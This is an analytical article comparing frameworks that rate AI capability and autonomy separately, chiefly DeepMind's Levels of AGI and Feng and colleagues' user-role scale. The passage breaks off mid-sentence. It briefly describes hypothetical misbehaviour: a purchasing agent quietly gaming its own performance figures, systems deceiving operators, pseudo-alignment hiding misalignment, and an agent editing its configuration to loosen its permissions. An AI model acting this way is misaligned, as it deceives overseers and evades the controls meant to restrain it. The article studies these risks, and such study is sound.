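# Separating capability levels from autonomy levels in frameworks for AGI

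## What it means to rate capability and autonomy separately

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the mental work people do, at least as well as they do. Researchers and companies have proposed several scales for tracking progress toward it, and some rate a system's capability and autonomy separately. The capability level records what the system can do in tests, and the autonomy level records how far it works without human involvement in a particular use. The best-known scheme comes from Google DeepMind. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, proposed one scale for capability and another for autonomy.

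Capability and autonomy are worth rating separately because the same model can be given different amounts of autonomy. An employee might ask a model about a contract, read the answer and decide what to do with it. Her employer might also give that model access to the company's email, files and payment system, and leave it to process invoices overnight, unsupervised. The model's benchmark scores are the same in both jobs, but the consequences of an error differ. If it misreads a contract in the first job, the employee gets a bad paragraph and may well notice. After the same mistake in the second, the company may have paid the wrong people by morning.

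People can judge the danger to some extent from a rating of the model alone. For example, a model that cannot write a convincing phishing email will not gain that ability by being given more permissions. Morris and colleagues write that capabilities "provide prerequisites for AI risks", but that the interface, task, scenario and user also have a substantial bearing on risk. All of these can change while the model stays the same. It is harder to say whether a separate autonomy rating captures what the capability rating misses, and the answer depends on what exactly the capability rating measures.

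### Performance and generality

Morris and colleagues divide capability into performance (depth), which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality (breadth), which is the range of tasks over which it reaches a given standard. Crossing the two produces a grid with one column for narrow systems, which handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and another for general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below are Morris and colleagues' approximate placements from 2023.

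| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none in 2023 |
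| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none in 2023 |

From Level 2 upward, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Level 4 is now called "Exceptional", but older discussions use its original name, "Virtuoso". In the framework, a general system at Level 5 is called artificial superintelligence.

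A general system's capability level is the level it reaches on most tasks. A Competent AGI must equal or beat at least 50% of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and an Expert AGI must equal or beat at least 90%. Suppose a model is at the 99th percentile on a third of all tasks, including breaking into computer networks, and at the 20th percentile on the rest. It would be rated an Emerging AGI, the same as a model that is mediocre at everything. Morris and colleagues are aware of this and want developers to publish the mix of levels in a model's documentation. They also warn that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter for safety, for example if it becomes strong at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. Adding an autonomy rating does not solve this problem, because the problem is in how capability is rated.

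The scale is also unfinished. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark, and they left open which tasks count toward generality and what share of them a system must pass, though they guessed that the share would be very high and probably short of 100%. Their rating of the chatbots of September 2023 was therefore an estimate. They judged that those chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at a Competent level but did mathematics and handled facts at an Emerging level. Because performance on most tasks seemed to be Emerging, they rated the chatbots Emerging overall.

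### Potential, not deployment

Six principles underlie the grid, and the one that matters most for autonomy is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". Deployment means putting a system to use with a particular interface, set of tools, task and group of users. Under this principle, a system that demonstrably can do the required tasks to the required standard earns the rating, even if nobody deploys it. Morris and colleagues argue that a definition requiring deployment would add legal, social and ethical hurdles unrelated to the technology. If AGI meant replacing a certain number of jobs, for instance, a law against replacing workers would lower a system's score even though the system had not changed. The principle also helps with safety testing, since evaluators can test for dangerous skills in an isolated environment without anyone releasing the system.

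A capability scale that rates a model's potential and ignores its deployment cannot also measure autonomy, in the sense of how much people leave to the system. Suppose a company makes its model ask permission before every payment on Monday and drops the requirement on Tuesday. The model has not changed, so its capability rating must stay the same, even though it works with more autonomy on Tuesday. The company changed the autonomy setting, which is the autonomy that a developer, company or user chooses for one deployment. Morris and colleagues therefore rate autonomy in a separate table, with six levels from no AI to a fully autonomous agent, and they say that the right level for a job is not necessarily the highest the model could manage.

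When capability and autonomy are rated separately, the ability to work alone for a long stretch without going wrong still counts as a capability, because an evaluator can test whether a system has it. So does knowing when to ask a person for help, which Morris and colleagues list among the skills a general system needs. In ordinary use, "autonomy" covers both the ability to act alone and the permission to do so, and switching between the two meanings causes much confusion.

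The paper's own evidence also makes potential hard to separate from deployment. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people can. They say it may be only Competent in practice, because most users cannot write the prompts that bring out its best work. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate deployed performance rather than idealized performance, which is in tension with the principle of rating potential. Perhaps the two fit together if evaluators measure the best a system can do through a realistic interface, but then the capability rating depends partly on which interface they choose. The rating also depends on how the human reference group is defined. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people in that group may use tools, including AI tools, and a system's percentile could shift a good deal depending on the answer.

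### Definitions that build autonomy in

OpenAI's 2018 charter instead includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system might be able to beat human professionals at nearly all paid work, while its owner uses it only as an adviser and has people carry out every step. In DeepMind's terms, this is a high-level AGI used at a low level of autonomy. Whether it meets the charter's definition is unclear. It does if "highly autonomous" describes what the system could do, but not if the phrase describes how the system operates. On the second reading, the owner could turn it into an AGI by changing a permission.

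Morris and colleagues include this definition among the nine they examine, but they object to a different part of it. They argue that economic value leaves out abilities that have no clear price, such as emotional intelligence, and that it seems to require deployment, because a system produces no economic value until someone uses it. They don't address the words "highly autonomous" in their critique, although they note in their conclusion that AGI "is not necessarily synonymous with autonomy".

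OpenAI has not kept to one wording. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out autonomy. In April 2026, the company's chief executive restated its mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) without defining AGI, and used the word "autonomy" only for something that users should have. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want". They also plan for OpenAI to build an automated AI researcher, and expect that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. Their plan still treats the extent of automation as something for people to decide, which is closer to DeepMind's picture than to the charter's.

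Definitions of AGI differ on more than autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares DeepMind's levels with two other definitions, one based on a psychological theory of human cognitive abilities and one from the AI researcher François Chollet that measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills. The paper concludes that the three definitions measure different quantities rather than giving three estimates of the same one. All three quantities, however, are properties of the system. If "highly autonomous" in the charter's definition refers to how a system operates, that definition also includes a fact about the system's circumstances.

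OpenAI's other scheme has five stages, which the company showed its employees in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) listed them as Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators and Organizations. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving* described them more fully. A Reasoner solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. An Agent can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf. An Innovator can invent new things, and AI at the last stage can do the work of a whole organization. Executives told staff that the company was at the first stage and close to the second, and they regarded the scheme as a work in progress. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI fell in the scheme, since no stage has that name.

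The second stage is a capability in DeepMind's sense, and an examiner could test an isolated system for it. The third is less clearly a capability, because acting for a user over several days requires accounts, permissions and a user willing to leave the system alone, as well as skill. A developer that has an excellent Reasoner but keeps it away from email and bank accounts would appear to have stalled on this ladder. If "can spend several days" refers only to potential, the ladder is a capability scale with a test of long tasks in the middle. Even then, it treats autonomous action as a stage of progress and cannot record an Innovator that works only when a person calls on it.

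Some commentary on these schemes overlooks the separate autonomy scale, and some treats autonomy as part of capability. Axios remarked that neither OpenAI's levels nor Google's refer to AI acting on its own initiative without human direction. That is true of the capability grid in Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which deliberately omits autonomy, but the paper's second table covers autonomy, and its top level is fully autonomous AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), which presents a method for sorting AI agents into risk tiers, describes *Levels of AGI* as making autonomy a central axis of both capability and risk, although the purpose of the second table is to keep autonomy out of the capability rating.

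### Older scales of automation

Engineers were rating automation decades before anyone rated AGI. The usual starting point is a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* while studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale runs from level 1, where a human does everything, to level 10, where the machine performs the whole task without help or direction. The levels in between differ in who selects an action and whether the person has to approve it, can veto it, or only hears about it afterward. Sheridan and Verplank thought level 10 was out of reach for undersea work because nobody yet had such robots or understood how to build them. They contributed the idea that control can pass to a machine by degrees, with the designer choosing the degree. The scale does not separately rate how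 good the machine is at the task.

A single scale of automation proved too coarse, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions (acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each its own level. A system might gather and analyze data with no human involvement and still leave every decision to a person. They intended the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, and they stressed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Morris and colleagues call this line of work computer-centric because it measures how much control a designer gives to the machine. Their own autonomy levels describe ways for a person and an AI system to work together, but they return to one level per use, so a system that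 analyzes data freely but acts only with approval gets a single label.

The most familiar scale today is the driving standard J3016, from the engineering society SAE International, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. Each level assigns roles to the driver and the system. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watching the road. At Level 3, the system drives in certain conditions, and the driver must take over on request. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over within those conditions, and Level 5 removes the limit on conditions. A carmaker with a very capable driving system could therefore still sell it as Level 2 by designing it for a driver who supervises throughout. Morris and colleagues used the SAE levels as a model of how a shared scale can clarify discussion of policy and progress. They also relate the two kinds of rating, suggesting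 that a car at SAE Level 5 would probably be a narrow AI at capability Level 4 or 5. The match is loose, as one would expect if the driving level specifies who does what but not how the car compares with the best human drivers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) came closer to a double rating with Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, a framework that rated a vehicle's independence from human control separately from the difficulty of its mission and of its environment. A robot that crosses a collapsed building unaided is no more independent of its operators than one that crosses an empty parking lot unaided, but its task is much harder. NIST's framework could record that difference, while the autonomy table in Levels of AGI has no place for it. Morris and colleagues name task and scenario among the factors that affect risk, but they gave neither its own scale.

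## The six autonomy levels in Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy, each a different way for a person and an AI system to share work. The levels range from the person working alone to the system working alone. For each level, they give examples, the capability levels at which they expect it to be workable, and some of the risks it introduces.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Examples | Capability levels that unlock it | Risks it introduces |
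|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | a person does everything | sketching on paper, typing in a text editor | none | none beyond those that already exist |
| 1: AI as a Tool | a person fully controls the task and automates minor parts of it | search engine, grammar checker, app that translates a sign | possible: Emerging Narrow AI; likely: Competent Narrow AI | loss of skills through over-reliance, disruption of established industries |
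| 2: AI as a Consultant | the AI has a substantive role, but only when a person invokes it | summarizing documents, generating code, recommending most of someone's entertainment | possible: Competent Narrow AI; likely: Expert Narrow AI, Emerging AGI | radicalization, targeted manipulation, over-trust |
| 3: AI as a Collaborator | person and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | training with a chess program, socializing with AI characters | possible: Emerging AGI; likely: Expert Narrow AI, Competent AGI | treating the AI as a person, rapid social change |
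| 4: AI as an Expert | the AI leads, and a person gives guidance and feedback or does subtasks | advancing scientific discovery, as in protein folding | possible: Exceptional Narrow AI; likely: Expert AGI | society-wide ennui, mass labor displacement, decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5: AI as an Agent | the AI is fully autonomous | autonomous personal assistant (not yet workable) | likely: Exceptional AGI, artificial superintelligence | misalignment, concentration of power |

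Both of the paper's scales use the word "Expert", but with different meanings. An Expert AGI performs at least as well as 90% of skilled adults on most tasks, while "AI as an Expert" means the system leads the work and a person assists. An Expert AGI used only to check someone's grammar is at autonomy Level 1. The autonomy scale also uses "Agent" to mean a fully autonomous system. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that this departs from the word's history, since most systems called AI agents are not fully autonomous.

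Suppose a policy analyst has to write a report. At Level 0 she types it in an ordinary text editor, and at Level 1 a grammar checker corrects her sentences while she controls everything else. At Level 2 she has a model summarize fifty documents, which is a substantial part of the job, but the model acts only when she asks. At Level 3 she and the model work out the argument together and each draft some sections. At Level 4 the model plans and writes the report, and she comments on drafts or finds a figure it needs. At Level 5 the model produces and delivers the report without her.

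The risks change with the division of work. An analyst who leaves her grammar to software may get worse at it. If she relies on a model's summaries, she may trust them too much, and someone who controls the model could use it to manipulate her. Working with a system as an equal makes it easier to treat it as a person, and Morris and colleagues mention parasocial relationships, one-sided attachments like those people form with celebrities or fictional characters. When AI leads the work, many people may lose their jobs or their sense of purpose. A fully autonomous system might be misaligned, pursuing goals nobody intended, and whoever controls such systems could become very powerful.

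Morris and colleagues offer these risks as examples. They don't say whether the risks of a lower level persist at a higher one, though some plainly do. For example, an analyst who hands over whole reports to an AI gets even less writing practice than one who uses a grammar checker.

### What unlocking means

Morris and colleagues connect their two scales by saying that a capability level unlocks an autonomy level, making it workable but not necessary. In the table, "possible" and "likely" describe whether people could successfully deploy and adopt that way of working. The entry for Competent AGI at Level 3 is therefore a prediction that, if such a system existed, working with it as an equal would probably succeed and become common, though people could also use it in other ways.

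A system can succeed in this sense without being safe. Recommender systems have been a great commercial success, but Morris and colleagues list radicalization among the risks at the autonomy level where they place these systems. Adoption also depends on price, law, habit and trust, which a model's test scores don't measure. People might avoid a way of working for decades because they dislike it, even though the technology is good enough.

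The table also doesn't forbid any combination of capability and autonomy, although the word "unlocking" suggests that it does. A reckless company could give an Emerging AGI full control of its customers' accounts, though the table implies that this would probably go badly. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework developed at ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead make capability a firm limit on autonomy. An assessor first rates what a system can do, and that rating determines the most autonomy the company may allow it.

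In either scheme, people still have to choose an autonomy level within the limit. Morris and colleagues expect designers and users to balance several considerations, including safety, and they allow the same AGI to run at different levels in different circumstances. In *Levels of AGI*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Morris (2024) repeats that higher capability makes more levels possible but does not determine which one is used.

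Readers of the framework sometimes miss this distinction. Lassiter and Bent summarize it as suggesting that higher levels of autonomy "are achieved" as capabilities progress, although the framework presents those levels as options that capabilities make available. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) object that earlier frameworks, including this one, suggest that powerful capabilities are useful only at the higher autonomy levels. They argue that capable models make effective agents at every level.

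Morris and colleagues say in the text that lower autonomy levels may remain desirable for some tasks even as AI improves, so this objection is fairer as a criticism of the table than of the text. Each row of the table lists only roughly the least capability at which a level becomes workable, so the Tool row contains only narrow systems. Someone who looked only at the table would not learn that an Exceptional AGI could also make an excellent tool.

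### Why narrow systems need higher performance

Morris and colleagues usually require higher performance from a narrow system than from a general one to unlock the same autonomy level. They think AI will probably work as a consultant if it is either an Expert Narrow AI or an Emerging AGI, which is two performance levels lower. At autonomy Level 3, the gap between Expert Narrow AI and Competent AGI is only one performance level.

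Levels of AGI attributes the difference to the uneven abilities of general systems. An Emerging AGI may be Competent or even Expert at a few tasks, so users can rely on it for those and do the rest another way. On those tasks, the general system may be about as good as the narrow one, though its overall rating doesn't show this. Relying on it this way works only if users know which tasks it is good at.

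The scale in *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) treats uneven ability in the opposite way. An agent's level is that of its weakest area of scientific work, so an agent with Level 3 abilities in experiments but Level 2 in reasoning and forming hypotheses counts as Level 2. Which treatment makes sense depends on whether the user can separate the tasks. Someone who wants a summary can ignore a model's poor arithmetic, but a biologist who leaves a whole study to an agent needs it to do every stage well.

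General systems have another advantage in the framework. Morris and colleagues suspect that Levels 3, 4 and 5 may work well only if a system has strong metacognitive abilities, such as learning when to ask a person for help and modeling what people think. Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework also counts metacognition among its ten faculties. But Levels of AGI gives training with a chess program as an example of collaboration, and an ordinary chess program cannot judge when to ask its opponent for help. Either this training is not really a collaboration between equals, or collaboration needs less metacognition than Morris and colleagues suspect.

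Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to classifying systems as either narrow or general, because generality comes in degrees. They rate both generality and autonomy from 0 to 5. A Waymo self-driving car gets a 4 for autonomy but a 2 for generality, because it handles the full set of driving tasks and nothing else.

Self-driving cars are also a problem for the unlocking predictions. A fully self-driving car would be a narrow AI in this framework, but "Levels of AGI" lists only general systems as likely to unlock autonomy Level 5. The table has no place for such a car unless it counts as less than fully autonomous. Perhaps Morris and colleagues were thinking of open-ended work, such as a personal assistant's, where a system constantly meets tasks its designers did not foresee.

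### Why the scale keeps a level without AI

Morris and colleagues argue that Level 0 will remain a sensible choice in many contexts, whether for education, enjoyment, assessment or safety. They use cars as an example. Even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, a learner will need a car that she controls herself, and an examiner will need to see her drive it unaided. Some enthusiasts will want to drive for pleasure. People may also have to drive when the technology fails or when extreme weather makes the sensors unreliable.

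Better technology could eventually remove at least part of the safety reason, because engineers can improve sensors. It would affect the other three reasons much less. However good the car becomes, riding in it won't teach the learner to drive or show the examiner whether she can. The point in these cases is for a person to do the work, as with a student's essay or a game of chess between friends. An organization that chooses Level 0 for such a purpose would have little reason to change its choice if a more capable model became available.

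### Cases that fit the levels badly

Levels of AGI classifies a sophisticated recommender system that supplies most of someone's entertainment as a consultant, which should act only when a person invokes it. But viewers don't ask a video app for each new clip. Opening the app may count as invoking it for the evening, but the system then chooses nearly everything the viewer sees, while the viewer skips some clips and lingers on others. This seems close to Level 4, where the AI drives the interaction and a person provides feedback.

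The difficulty seems to be that the levels track who starts and leads the work, but a system can greatly influence someone who remains formally in charge. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate such influence separately from autonomy, as part of efficacy, which is a system's ability to affect its environment, including through people. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for efficacy because it could sway what people thought and decided, although it could not act online itself. A recommender system could similarly have modest autonomy and a large effect on its viewers.

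Protein folding, by contrast, is rated too high. Morris and colleagues give it as an example of Level 4, presumably referring to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that they say predicts a protein's shape better than the world's top scientists can. But a biologist chooses the protein, submits its sequence and decides what to do with the prediction, so AlphaFold is a consultant or even a tool by the table's definitions. Morris and colleagues seem to have put it at Level 4 because it is so good at its task, which the capability scale already measures.

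Zheng and colleagues argue that scales modeled on human roles or on the levels of driving automation often combine what a system can do and what it is permitted to do into one progression. They do not single out *Levels of AGI*, but the criticism applies here. The name "Expert" makes this mistake more likely, because in ordinary speech it describes a person's skill, and an expert may well take instructions from someone less skilled.

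Systems that combine a lot of automation with close human control are also hard to place on a single scale. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks the two can coexist, and Morris and colleagues consider their approach compatible with his view. But in their levels, the person's share of control shrinks as the system's share grows. An agent might write software for hours while an engineer watches every step and can stop it at any moment. It needs no help, but it has very little freedom from supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept the trade-off that Shneiderman rejects, and say that autonomy can rise only if outside direction or oversight becomes weaker or less frequent. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "autonomous", since it depends on whether watching a system without intervening makes it less autonomous.

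### Risks to a deployment and risks to a society

Some of the risks in the table arise from the use of AI across a whole society. No single deployment causes mass labor displacement, ennui, or the decline of human exceptionalism, and a hospital can do little about them by running its diagnostic system at Level 3 rather than Level 4. Even at Level 1, whether a tool disrupts an industry depends on how many people use it. A hospital can do more about over-trust, since it can check whether its own doctors accept bad advice and change how the system presents advice.

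An organization could therefore use the table to anticipate over-trust, but anticipating labor displacement would require knowing which levels thousands of organizations had chosen. Jobs may also disappear at lower levels than the table indicates. If a coding assistant at Level 2 lets three programmers do the work of five, their employer may dismiss the other two, even though the assistant acts only when a programmer asks it to.

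Elsewhere in the paper, Morris and colleagues attach some of the same risks to capability levels. They associate job displacement with Expert AGI. They expect many concerns about existential risk to emerge at Exceptional AGI and superintelligence, where a system might deceive its operators to achieve a badly specified goal. Google DeepMind's safety report, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also links severe risks from misuse and misalignment with Exceptional AGI.

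These lists agree with the autonomy table, since Morris and colleagues predict that Expert AGI will unlock Level 4 and that Exceptional AGI and superintelligence will unlock Level 5. Because the table pairs greater autonomy with greater capability, readers can't tell from it whether the danger comes from the system's ability or from the decision to let it act unsupervised. The table lists no risks for cases that would help separate the two, such as an Exceptional AGI that people use only as a tool or an Emerging AGI that runs a business unsupervised.

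### The alignment condition at Level 5

Morris and colleagues say the definition of Level 5 implies that the system can act in an aligned way without continuous human oversight and can identify when to consult people. Identifying when to consult people is a capability, but acting in an aligned way depends at least partly on propensity, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. The top level of the autonomy scale therefore rates the system itself as well as how people use it.

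Suppose a company lets two systems do its purchasing without supervision and with the same permissions. One reliably buys what the company needs, while the other quietly favors suppliers that make its own performance figures look good. They would be at the same level on a scale that measured only freedom from supervision. By Morris and colleagues' definition, only the reliable system is at Level 5, and the other has no obvious level. It can't be at Level 4, because nobody is giving it guidance or feedback.

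"Levels of AGI" nevertheless lists misalignment as one of two risks for Level 5. If alignment is part of the definition, a misaligned system is not at Level 5 and the risk cannot arise there. The word "can" may resolve this contradiction, since a system that can act in an aligned way might still fail to do so, just as a good driver can still crash. Level 5 would then require the ability to act in an aligned way without specifying how reliably the system does so. But a person deciding whether to leave a system unsupervised mostly wants to know what it will do, so this reading makes the condition much less reassuring.

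In *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) adopt the framework, and their version has the same problem. They name the top level "Value-Aligned Agent", but the threat they describe at that level is pseudo-alignment, in which outwardly cooperative behavior conceals misalignment. An inspector who saw only the cooperative behavior would give such a system the same rating as a truly aligned one. Su and colleagues also distinguish the lower levels by features such as memory, planning and reflection on past failures, so their autonomy scale includes capability even at those levels.

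Other scales do not require alignment at their top level. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), Mirsky defines Level 4 as full autonomy that a human can override, and Level 5 as full autonomy in all conditions. At Feng and colleagues' Level 5, the user can only watch the agent or switch it off in an emergency. They could therefore name existing systems as examples in June 2025, including Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates research. Morris and colleagues mark their Level 5 as "not yet unlocked". These classifications do not conflict, because a program can operate in a game without human help long before anyone could trust it to consult people at the right moment in ordinary life.

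It is hard to build an agent that recognizes when to hand control to a person. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent email, ran commands and managed files on their own, but they could not reliably recognize when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner. This put them at Level 2 on Mirsky's scale, because Level 3 requires an agent to notice its limits and hand over control before it gets stuck. Morris and colleagues suggest that this skill matters from Level 3 upward on their own scale, but they include it only in the definition of Level 5.

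Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate alignment from autonomy more cleanly. They define full autonomy as performing all tasks without oversight or control. They add that this is not a desirable goal unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned. An investigator using their scale can say that a system was fully autonomous and misaligned, the combination people most fear. Morris and colleagues' definition makes more sense as a design goal, because it describes the only kind of fully autonomous system worth having. Mitchell and colleagues reject even that goal in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). Their levels rise as users provide less input and developers write less of the code, and they hold that risk increases with the level.

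Presgraves (2026) makes a different criticism in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, that the whole table describes human deployment choices instead of a system's own capacity for self-direction. Presgraves, an independent researcher, proposes testing for that capacity by removing every prompt, schedule and outside event and seeing whether the system still does anything. Only one of six systems passed, and Presgraves had built it and was the only rater. Presgraves describes the table's lower levels accurately, but Morris and colleagues set out to record deployment choices. The description is less accurate for Level 5, because a company cannot align a system by changing a permission.

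### Predictions and judgments

Morris and colleagues rightly call their unlocking levels "our predictions", since they report no experiment, survey or count of deployments to support the "possible" and "likely" entries and attach no probabilities to either word. They also chose the examples and risks by judgment. They give no procedure for assigning a system to an autonomy level, so two careful people could disagree about the recommender without either being wrong.

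Researchers could check some of the predictions by recording how organizations use AI, at which autonomy level, and whether the arrangement lasts. They would also need to know each system's capability level, but without an agreed benchmark they can only estimate it. A failed deployment would therefore be hard to interpret. The table might be wrong about what a Competent AGI can handle, the system might never have been a Competent AGI, or customers might have disliked a product that worked.

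Aguilera Briones proposes asking of any definition of AGI who wrote it, who has an interest in the result, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it. The same questions apply to autonomy levels. Staff at an AI developer wrote the table and decided where the examples go. This doesn't make their placements wrong, but a regulator would want someone outside the company to check them before writing the levels into a rule.

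Morris and colleagues do not seem to have answered the criticisms of their autonomy levels in print. Morris (2025) wrote about AGI again in a feature article for *ACM Interactions*, but that article discusses how researchers in human-computer interaction could help make the technology useful and limit its harms. Some people who need autonomy levels for practical work have used other scales. Liu and colleagues, for example, cite *Levels of AGI* in their method for sorting agents by risk, but use Feng and colleagues' scale to rate how much freedom an agent has from its user.

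## Autonomy levels defined by the user's role

Liu and colleagues chose the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, in which Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. They name the five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The user is whoever makes the initial request, and may be another AI system. If someone asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialist agent, the chatbot is that agent's user.

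Feng and colleagues also see the choice of level as freer than Morris and colleagues do. They treat autonomy as a design decision that a developer can change while the agent's capabilities and environment stay the same. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weaker agent can have a lot if its tasks are simple and well defined. They count an agent's tools toward its agency, which they treat as separate from its autonomy.

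### One agent at five levels

Feng and colleagues illustrate the claim with one hypothetical agent, whose model can operate a computer through the screen about as well as OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares an ordinary computer with its user. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools, computer and request are the same at every level.

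| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who can take over | Controls the developer must provide | Examples, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | the user | the user is in control throughout | planning by the user; the agent acts only on request or with approval | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2: Collaborator | both | the user, at any point | handover in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
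| 3: Consultant | the agent, with the user's comments | perhaps nobody, though the user can pause the agent and request changes | ways to give detailed feedback as well as approval | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| 4: Approver | the agent | nobody, though the user can reject an action that needs approval | approval for consequential actions; conditions the user can set | Devin, Manus |
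| 5: Observer | the agent | nobody | an emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

At Level 1 the user decides to search the web first and look for data later. The agent suggests search terms, summarizes reports on request and offers code for the charts. It may be able to plan the whole project, but it leaves that to the user. Feng and colleagues think this level suits high-stakes expert work and people learning a skill.

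At Level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. She gives the agent the reports to read and keeps the hypotheses and data analysis for herself, and the two work in parallel. If the agent gets stuck in a loop or starts inventing references, she can take over that part of the work.

The Level 3 agent plans the project and does most of it, but asks the user which areas of the literature to explore and whether its sources are reliable. If she wants to see the research questions before data analysis begins, she has to ask the agent to rewrite the plan, because she can't edit it herself. She can also pause the agent and have it redo a step.

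At Level 4, the agent shows the user its plan only to inform her. Before it starts, she can list the actions that need her approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent then chooses the datasets and methods itself. When it is ready to write, it proposes a casual, bulleted document and asks her to confirm. A Level 3 agent might instead have asked what she wanted from the report.

At Level 5 the user gets a finished report, with code and figures. She can follow the agent's activity log but cannot redirect it. Feng and colleagues say the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They suggest possible exceptions for agents in closed environments, and for work so complex that a user's interventions would make it worse.

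The levels also differ in how the agent handles an article it cannot open. The Level 2 agent tells the user, who decides whether the article is worth getting. The Level 4 agent asks for the user's password and skips the article if it still cannot open it. The Level 5 agent has to find another way to get the article or do without it. The environment therefore differs slightly between levels, because a user's password gives the agent access to material that the Level 5 agent cannot read.

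### Two meanings of "consultant"

The two frameworks use the word "consultant" for opposite roles. In "Levels of AGI", the AI is the consultant and waits for a person to call on it. In Feng and colleagues' framework, the agent leads the work and calls on the user, who is the consultant. Readers can easily confuse the two uses, particularly in surveys such as Lassiter and Bent's, which has both scales in nearby tables.

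"Levels of AGI" and Feng and colleagues' scale number similar arrangements differently. An analyst who asks a model to summarize fifty documents is using "AI as a Consultant", Level 2 in "Levels of AGI", but on Feng and colleagues' scale she is an operator at Level 1. If an agent plans her report and asks for her advice along the way, she is a consultant at Level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale, while the arrangement would be "AI as an Expert", Level 4, in "Levels of AGI". Both scales have a collaborator, at Level 3 in "Levels of AGI" and Level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. "A Level 3 agent" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the scale.

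### What the developer changes

Feng and colleagues sketched the five versions of their agent but did not build them. Working software shows that at least part of the idea is practical. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose coding agents can run at three levels. At "assist" the agent only answers questions and proposes changes, at "approve" it acts but needs confirmation for certain steps, and at "autopilot" it acts without confirmation. The developers can move an agent between levels by changing its approval settings rather than the model.

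Defining the levels also required deciding which steps need confirmation. At the middle level, an agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but it must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory. Otherwise it could edit its own configuration file and change the permissions that are supposed to restrain it.

Such rules work because the software enforces them whatever the agent decides. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) calls a fixed pause of this kind a checkpoint and distinguishes it from escalation, in which the agent itself decides to stop and involve a person. A developer can install a checkpoint with a few lines of code, but escalation works only if the agent identifies the right moment. Feng and colleagues' Levels 3 and 4 depend partly on escalation. Feng and colleagues list as open questions how an agent should know when to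 consult its user and which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

A developer may also be able to choose an autonomy level that isn't justified. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) adapts the five roles to agents that analyze satellite images during disasters. It calls autonomy a design choice, specifies the evidence an agent needs at each level, and concludes that current evidence supports only Levels 1 and 2.

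### Assisted evaluation

If developers can change autonomy without changing capability, an ordinary capability benchmark won't reveal an agent's autonomy level. Feng and colleagues therefore propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a user stands by to help the agent with benchmark tasks. The user can be a person or another AI system. The examiners first set a threshold, T, for the accuracy or completion rate that counts as success, and then proceed in three steps:

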